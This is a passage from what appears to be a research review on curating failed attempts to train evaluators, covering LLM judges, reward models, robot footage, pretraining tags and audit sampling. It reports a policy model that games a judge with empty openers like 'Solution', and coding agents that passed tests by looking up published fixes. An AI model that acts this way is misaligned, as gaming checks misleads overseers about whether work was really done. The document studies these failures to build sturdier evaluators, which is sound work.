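Some evaluators have blind spots so simple that a developer can write the missing negative examples almost mechanically. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) found one when a training run collapsed. They were training a language model to answer questions, using a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge each answer against a reference solution. The smaller model soon stopped answering and produced only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the judge accepted them.

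The researchers then tested judges that were current in 2024 and 2025 on ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, all of which the judges should have rejected. The table gives the share accepted across five sets of questions, and the highest share for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
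| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 ordinary judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 manufactured negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To make the negatives, Zhao and colleagues drew 20,000 examples from the existing training data, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step answer to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical negative contains only a statement that "to solve the problem" it is necessary to find two sets and their intersection. They labelled all of these as wrong and made sure none matched the ten test responses.

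The last three rows start from the same model. Training on ordinary judgments removed most of the problem, and the manufactured negatives removed most of the rest. They helped most on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions, where average acceptance fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The extra negatives didn't make the judge too strict. With them, its accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary answers, fell slightly from 95.00% to 94.45%, while its accuracy on the harder version rose from 82.5% to 84.4%. A first sentence that contains no solution is almost always a failed answer, so few of these negatives were mislabeled. Negatives for subtle faults are harder to label reliably.

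Developers can also reduce the problem without retraining. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. This suits mathematics, where a judge can compare two final answers, but many other kinds of answer can't be understood without the question. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote was unreliable, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate on the same problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

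### Learning the mark instead of the fault

The main risk of all these methods is that the evaluator learns to detect the alteration. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a cue that an evaluator could learn in this way in one source of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a widely used collection of preference pairs. Every rejected answer from that source contained a stray formatting token of the kind that marks the start of a turn in a conversation, and no accepted answer did. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the accepted ones had a single turn. The source made up about 30% of the collection and consisted mainly of mathematics and code.

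A reward model can get every one of those pairs right without reading the mathematics, and once it does, it learns almost nothing else from them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gradient that widens the gap between two scores has size 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the model already gives to the correct choice. With no gap, the gradient is 0.5. If the formatting token alone produces a gap of 6, *P* is 0.9975 and the gradient falls to 0.0025, about 200 times smaller, so the model barely learns from the wrong step in the solution.

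Chen and colleagues excluded the whole source from their training data. They didn't train a reward model with it for comparison, so we don't know how much harm it would have done. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't show the harm, because those pairs contain the token too.

They kept another collection in which a language model had inserted bugs into working code. The collection's developers had removed comments that mentioned the bugs, since these would have made the altered code easy to identify.

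Robot data can contain subtler signs that a failure was manufactured. A clipped video often ends with the arm still reaching, while in a natural failure the arm may have withdrawn and left the cup on the saucer's rim. An evaluator could learn to judge a task unfinished because the arm is still in the way, and then pass the cup on the rim. RoboReward's results fit this possibility, since leaving the clips out of training hurt the model on the manufactured part of the test and hardly affected it on RoboArena. The results don't establish it, because RoboArena's natural training failures could have made the clips redundant there. The wording of relabelled instructions could also reveal that they were manufactured. RoboReward used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, which removes one difference between them and the relabelled ones.

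McAleese and colleagues tested for such marks by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size. The small models' difficulty suggests there were no obvious marks, but larger models may be detecting either the bugs themselves or a contractor's style, and the test can't show which. A sharper test for relabelled videos would hide the video. If a classifier can still predict the grade from the instruction alone, the wording reveals it.

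### Failures that a robot makes by reacting

Tian and colleagues raise a deeper objection for robots. They argue that altered successes "cannot faithfully represent closed-loop failure modes", meaning failures that build up as a robot responds to the results of its own actions. Suppose a gripper nudges a cup sideways. The next image shows the cup somewhere it never stood in the training data, so the policy reaches badly, knocks the cup over and keeps pushing it along the table.

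The objection is strongest against methods that reuse footage. Relabelling, clipping and reversing only change the labels, selection or order of frames from successful recordings. If no successful recording shows the cup on its side, none of these negatives will either. Methods that run the robot with altered actions do create new scenes. But a robot replaying a fixed list of actions doesn't react to what happens, so its failures may still lack the hesitations and repeated attempts of a real policy.

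Tian and colleagues support their view with ReWiND's poor results on RoboArena, where it rewarded attempts that people marked down. But they trained ReWiND only on Open X-Embodiment, while its developers also use about five demonstrations per training task from the robot's own surroundings. When the developers left out those demonstrations, ReWiND's score for ordering failures, near-successes and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.18, a much larger drop than when they left out the reversed videos. The poor results on RoboArena may therefore reflect the lack of local demonstrations more than any weakness of manufactured negatives.

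Lee and colleagues counter that although natural failures are realistic, RoboArena's all come from one robot platform, whereas altering successes can supply failures for every robot, scene and task that a lab has recorded. Their ablation supports this claim about coverage for manufactured failures, but it includes no natural failures from those other robots, so it doesn't test whether the claim holds for them.

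A direct comparison of the two kinds of negative example doesn't settle the dispute. In *World Models Dream of Success*, a simulator learned more from altered demonstrations than from a policy's own failures, but only on a test made of altered demonstrations. Tian and colleagues call for better ways to manufacture data for use alongside real failures.

Whether negatives made from successes are enough probably depends on the kind of failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that vision-language models notice a dropped object far more often than a wrong destination, but does not establish what training each kind of failure requires. A reversed video resembles a drop, and a changed instruction resembles a wrong destination, so these negatives may be enough for some such failures. To get an example of a robot knocking over a cup and continuing to push it, a lab would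 have to let a policy fail and keep the recording.

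## How to curate data so that evaluators see failures

A model that learns by imitation needs clean examples, but cleaning the data removes the failed attempts that its evaluator needs. A lab can store every attempt and draw one dataset for training the model and another for training the evaluator.

### One store, three datasets

In the cup-and-saucer example, the pipeline reduced 1,000 attempts, 400 of them failures, to 330 recordings, nearly all of them successes. Suppose the filters instead add notes to each attempt's record and delete nothing. The record holds the footage, the instruction, the policy that made the attempt, the outcome, and how the lab determined it. It also holds the reason for any rejection, such as "failed the position check", "near copy of attempt 212" or "annotators split 2–1".

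Before running any filter, the lab sets aside 100 random attempts as a test set, with about 60 successes and 40 failures. The policy trains on the roughly 297 remaining attempts that pass every filter. The evaluator trains on all 900 remaining attempts, about 540 successes and 360 failures. The lab can deduplicate the evaluator's data as long as it handles successes and failures separately and stores a count for each group of copies. It doesn't have to use every failure, since one coding reward model did best with two successes for every failure.

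It helps to record why work was rejected, because some rejected work is good. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team examined practice tasks built from GitHub changes. Tasks that its agent never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, including one test that accepted only a misspelled message. If a correct program is recorded only as "failed", an evaluator trained on that record learns to reject good work. Recording which test the program failed lets the lab withdraw every label that depended on that test if it proves faulty.

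Passing attempts need equally full records. The Qwen Team found that agents sometimes passed the tests by looking up the published fix. Across three benchmarks, an agent trained without monitoring passed cleanly in 40.2% of attempts and passed after a suspicious shortcut in another 28.6%, so about two fifths of its passes were doubtful. The team could find these because it had logged commands, network access and edits as well as the final code. Penalising the shortcuts during training cut suspicious passes to 0.6% and raised clean passes to 60.5%. The team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so these figures leave out any shortcut the monitor didn't detect.

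No published experiment appears to compare a whole pipeline of this kind with an ordinary one. The best support comes from the robot simulators, where training on failures improved a model's predictions of outcomes but made the same model worse at opening a drawer.

### Tagging text instead of deleting it

Separate datasets are harder to arrange in pretraining because developers turn the same pretrained language model into both chatbots and classifiers. Many developers still delete unwanted text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing near-copies, sexual content, and sensitive personal data from the corpus. Developers could instead keep bad text and label it as bad.

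*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared marking bad text with deleting it, using models with 124 million parameters. To mark the text, the researchers scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it according to the score. They trained a model on all the marked text, then started its output with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. Deleting the worst documents came second on toxicity, but it did better than marking at getting models to follow a Python style guide and produce working code.

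The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers marked single sentences but deleted whole documents. Their markers worked much better on sentences than on documents. Similarly, Rathi and Radford found that deleting single tokens suppressed an unwanted ability as well as deleting whole documents did, and harmed other abilities less. So marking's advantage over deletion may come partly from being applied to smaller pieces of text.

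A tagged model can in principle also act as an evaluator. It estimates how probable a sentence *x* is after each marker, and Bayes' rule turns the two estimates into a judgment:

odds(bad | *x*) = P(bad) / P(good) × P(*x* | bad) / P(*x* | good).

Suppose 5% of sentences are bad, and a sentence is ten times as probable after the tag "bad" as after "good". The odds that it is bad are 0.05/0.95 × 10 ≈ 0.53, or a 34% chance. A model trained only on the good sentences has learned only P(*x* | good), so it can't make this comparison. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general language tasks such as judging sentiment, and the tagged models came closest to the performance of models trained normally. They didn't test their models as detectors of toxic text.

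In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several methods at a larger scale. They tagged harmful text by inserting a marker at random points, rewrote other harmful pages to explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Together, these methods reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%. Rewriting is less useful for an evaluator than tagging because it replaces the bad example. In one case, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. A model can learn the history from the new version, but a classifier must still be trained on pages like the original to recognise them.

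*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on recognition. The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, introducing the tagged and rewritten text from the start in one, after 20% of training in another, and after 60% in a third. Another model trained only on safe text. They then trained linear probes on each model's internal activity to separate safe web text from harmful text. The probes worked best on the model that had seen tags from the start. Without the tags, introducing the rewritten text earlier helped only slightly.

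This favours tagging over deletion, with two reservations. The tags and the probes' labels came from the same safety rubric, so the tagged model had already been trained on something close to the test. None of the models trained on harmful text that was neither tagged nor rewritten, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaving the text in unchanged would have worked as well as tagging.

Sam and colleagues also used the tag while generating text. The model acted as its own evaluator, keeping ten possible continuations and repeatedly dropping the half most likely to lead to the harm marker. This worked best when tagging had begun at the start of training. With ordinary sampling, the safest models had trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run. The model that never saw harmful text was the least safe before any further training.

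The evidence for quality tags is more mixed. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents from 1 to 5 and put each document's grade in front of it. On mathematics, training on the top three grades worked better than training on the top grade alone, which eventually made the model worse as it kept repeating a small dataset. The comparison left out the bottom two grades, so it provides little evidence about the value of very bad text.

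Their model learned what the grades meant in mathematics. It solved 52.1% of grade-school problems when the prompt began with "medium" and 28.7% when it began with "low". But on one set of programming tasks, it scored 58.5% with "low" and 50.3% with "high". The grades covered writing style and educational value, and the judge often marked down sound code for explaining too little. A lab that wants an evaluator to find bugs should tag the bugs, because a general quality grade can be low even when the code is sound.

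Even the source of a text can serve as a tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models trained on texts with their web addresses attached wrote less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address. Tagging doesn't replace deletion for dangerous knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues removed so that nobody could elicit it from the model.

### Which failures to keep first

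People can't label everything in the store, so the lab has to choose what to label. The most useful failures are usually those that the current evaluator accepts. Under log loss, the gradient from a failure, taken with respect to the evaluator's logit, equals the probability of success the evaluator assigns to it. A failure scored at 0.95 therefore has nearly 50 times the effect of one scored at 0.02.

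OpenAI used this idea for PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on individual steps in mathematics solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted to train an evaluator that could find the first wrong step. They mostly showed annotators solutions that the best current evaluator scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, so the evaluator must have misjudged at least one step in each.

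Repeating this project with randomly chosen solutions would have cost too much, so the researchers measured the saving in a smaller experiment, with a large evaluator in place of the annotators. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. An evaluator trained on random solutions needed about 2.6 times as many to perform as well as one trained on this selection.

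The advantage seemed to shrink when the researchers selected 200 of the 1,000 solutions, probably because the selection became less varied. Retraining the selector as new labels arrived was unstable and gave no improvement, although it ought to help. The saving also measures how fast a small evaluator learned from a large one's labels, which would have included any mistakes the large one made.

Later results on hard examples are mixed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* improved its reward model with pairs like those the model had gotten wrong, but Qi and colleagues' hardest pairs helped mainly on chat. Labels have also become easier to get in some fields. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses programs that check logic to label steps, without human annotators. Careful selection matters most for data that no program can check, such as robot footage.

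Choosing failures that the evaluator accepts also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 10,000 solutions are labelled wrong, but 200 of them are correct and just formatted unusually. If the evaluator accepts 180 of those and 490 of the 9,800 real failures, 27% of the accepted solutions are mislabelled, compared with 2% overall. In PRM800K, annotators read the selected solutions step by step and could catch these errors. A lab that adds the selected solutions to its training data without reading them will teach its evaluator to reject correct work.

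Next, the lab should add near misses and store each with the success it resembles, since both the World-VLA-Loop simulator and the vulnerability detector did worse when their training data lacked one side of the contrast. The evaluator also needs failures from several generators, including the one it will judge, as Pan and colleagues' coding verifier did. Each new generator will make some new mistakes, so the lab should add a sample of its failures to the training data before relying on the old evaluator.

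### Evaluation runs, logs and complaints

Labs already produce many natural failures when they test their models, as in RoboArena. Tian and colleagues call for more shared evaluation of this kind and for labs to release the failures. Attempts used for training can no longer serve as a test, so a lab has to decide which ones to hold back before training starts.

Deployment logs contain failures that no test designer thought of. Possible signs of one include a user undoing an edit, pasting in an error message or sending the same request for the third time. Users' complaints are more direct evidence of what went wrong.

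*The Verification Horizon* describes the largest such collection among the studies covered so far, drawn from 125,528 conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model, Qwen-Plus, labeled each user message as approving, critical or neither, and quoted evidence for the label. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the messages were critical and 3.5% approving. Mistakes in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of the criticism, and misunderstandings for another 21.1%.

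The Qwen Team counted about 79,000 negative signals as clear and fair enough to use, but its two checks on their reliability are weaker than they look because both rely on Qwen-Plus's judgments. In the first, Qwen-Plus also judged whether each user was being fair, and rated 98.9% of evaluations reasonable and about 0.8% of the criticism unfair. In the second, 60.8% of the messages in failed conversations were critical, compared with 7.6% in successful ones, but Qwen-Plus had decided which conversations failed after reading the same messages. The transcripts it read also left out most of the output from the assistant's tools, so they often didn't show whether the code worked.

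Neither check involves a person rereading the conversations, though adding that step would take little work. If engineers reread the conversations behind 400 random negative signals and found that 20 of the signals were mistaken, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 2 points.

The collection also has gaps. Qwen-Plus had instructions to treat doubtful messages as neutral because it is "better to miss than to mislabel", so mild or indirect criticism tends to be left out. Users can complain only about faults they notice, and may even thank the model for work that contains a hidden security flaw, so the absence of a complaint is poor evidence of success. An evaluator trained on complaints also needs confirmed successes and some checked conversations in which nobody complained.

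The team used the signals to train the coding agent, not an evaluator. It argued that an improving agent would learn to exploit a fixed reward model. How much an evaluator would improve from training on complaints remains untested.

### Auditing what the filters reject

Suppose the filters reject 100,000 items. The lab keeps a random 2%, whatever the reason for rejection, and people label these 2,000 items. They find 300 acceptable, so about 15% of the rejections were wrong. The margin of error is

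1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, and the true figure probably lies between 13.4% and 16.6%.

Each item had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each selected item represents 50. The lab can estimate that it rejected 300 × 50 = 15,000 acceptable items and 1,700 × 50 = 85,000 real failures.

The weights matter when the lab combines samples taken at different rates. Say the filters also passed 60,000 items, and people labelled a random 6,000 of them.

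| Pile | Labelled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the filters | 6,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Rejected by the filters | 2,000 | 1,700 | 50 | 85,000 |

Simply pooling the labels gives 2,000 failures in 8,000 items, or 25%. With the weights, the estimate is 88,000 in 160,000, or 55%.

The same correction applies to an evaluator's failure recall. Suppose the evaluator flags 120 of the 300 failures in the passed sample and 1,530 of the 1,700 in the rejected sample. Its recall is 40% on the passed items and 82.5% on the pooled labels. Weighting each passed item by 10 and each rejected item by 50 gives (120 × 10 + 1,530 × 50) / 88,000, or 88%. The evaluator catches most failures overall but misses most of those that get past the filters, so the lab needs both the weighted recall and the recall on passed items.

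A lab can also multiply each item's loss by its weight during training. This restores the true proportion of failures, but a single wrong label in the rejected sample then counts 50 times.

Random sampling captures common failures well but can miss rare ones. If 100 of the rejected items show the same unusual fault, a 2% sample will contain two of them on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The lab can sample suspicious groups more heavily, for example by keeping every rejected item that the evaluator accepts, as long as it gives every other rejected item some chance of selection and records the probabilities so that it can reweight the sample.

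### A test set that bypasses the filters

The final test set should come from all attempts, before any filter runs. A simple random sample of these attempts needs no weights and doesn't depend on accurate records of what each filter did. In the child-protection study, researchers could see the damage from screening only when the test data included the screened-out calls.

People should label the test items without seeing the filters' verdicts. Otherwise, when a filter misses a failure, its verdict may lead the annotator to miss it too. The lab also has to keep other recordings of the same attempts out of the training data and draw a new sample when the generator changes.

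Some test items will have no clear answer. Dropping them brings back the agreement filter, so it is better to give them their own label. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a step as neutral and decided later how to count it. Qwen3Guard, one of the guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited, has a "controversial" label for text whose safety depends on context. Suppose a test set has 940 clear items and 60 unclear ones, and an evaluator judges 880 of the clear items correctly. Its accuracy is 93.6% on the clear items and between 88% and 94% on the whole set, depending on how many of the unclear ones count as correct.

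A random test set may contain too few near misses to measure how well the evaluator detects them. If 20 of 2,000 items are near misses and the evaluator flags 15 of them, its recall on near misses is 75%, plus or minus roughly 19 points. The lab can add a second test set made up of near misses and report the results separately.

### The costs of keeping failures

Labelling is the most obvious burden. At five minutes an item, the audit of 2,000 rejections would take about 167 hours. Storage can also be large. Mohri and colleagues found that the pipeline for DCLM-Baseline keeps only 2.1% of its raw web text, so the rejected text would take up about 47 times as much space as the corpus. A random 2% of the rejected text would take up slightly less space than the corpus. For public web pages, a lab can store just each page's address in the archive and the reason it was rejected.

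Privacy is harder, because a store of rejected text collects the personal details that a filter was meant to remove. User conversations and footage from people's homes raise the same problem. For most purposes, a lab can replace names and numbers with invented ones before storing an item. It can also limit who has access and set a date for deletion. An evaluator that has to catch leaks of personal data needs examples of leaks, but examples with invented details may be enough if they contain nothing that marks them as fake.

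Some material shouldn't go into the store. Images of child abuse are illegal to possess in most countries, a collection of working attack code would be valuable to a thief, and labeling abusive text exposes people to it. For such material, a lab may have to record only the category and the number of examples, and accept that its evaluator will learn less.

A generator may also imitate failures that the lab stored for the evaluator. *No Safe Dose* (2026) links unsafe images in the training data of image generators to unsafe images in their output. Filtering barely affected image quality, which is a good reason to keep the generator's dataset clean. Some output was still unsafe even when the filter had removed everything it flagged, which the paper attributes mainly to the generators' ability to combine harmless elements into something unsafe. Later fine-tuning also undid part of the benefit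 of filtering.

A clean dataset isn't always best for the generator, though. The Qwen Team trained coding agents on the engineers' conversations and varied the weight on the parts that users had criticised. With no weight on those parts, the agents averaged 37.2% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 41.8% at full weight and 44.4% at a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0.5 gave only 35.1%, so the pattern is erratic and the best result may be partly luck. The team did better with a method that makes criticised behaviour less likely and approved behaviour more likely, which scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% for plain imitation. This method needs the failures and their labels, so a lab that deletes them limits its generator too.

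### Practices compared

| Practice | Failures it preserves | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate datasets for generator and evaluator | Every recorded failure | Indirect: failures have improved outcome prediction and harmed robot control in the same model |
| Tagging bad text instead of deleting it | Toxic and harmful text | Good for generators; for recognition, one set of probes on 1.7-billion-parameter models |
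| Choosing failures the evaluator accepts | Convincing wrong answers | Direct but small-scale, with a model supplying the labels; later results on hard examples are mixed |
| Keeping near misses with matching successes | Failures that differ in one decisive detail | Direct for one code detector and one robot simulator, without controls for the amount of data |
| Sampling several generators | Mistakes typical of each generator | Direct for one coding verifier, but the amount of data may also have mattered |
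| Collecting logs and complaints | Failures that users notice | Untested for evaluators; a language model rated the reliability of the largest collection |
| Deduplicating within each outcome and storing counts | Failures that closely resemble successes, and their frequency | Argument, with partial support from the code detector |
| Random audits with weights | Common failures of every kind, in proportion | Follows from probability theory; rare failures can still escape |
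| A test set drawn before filtering | Obvious, subtle and unclear failures | Follows from probability theory, with direct support from the child-protection study |
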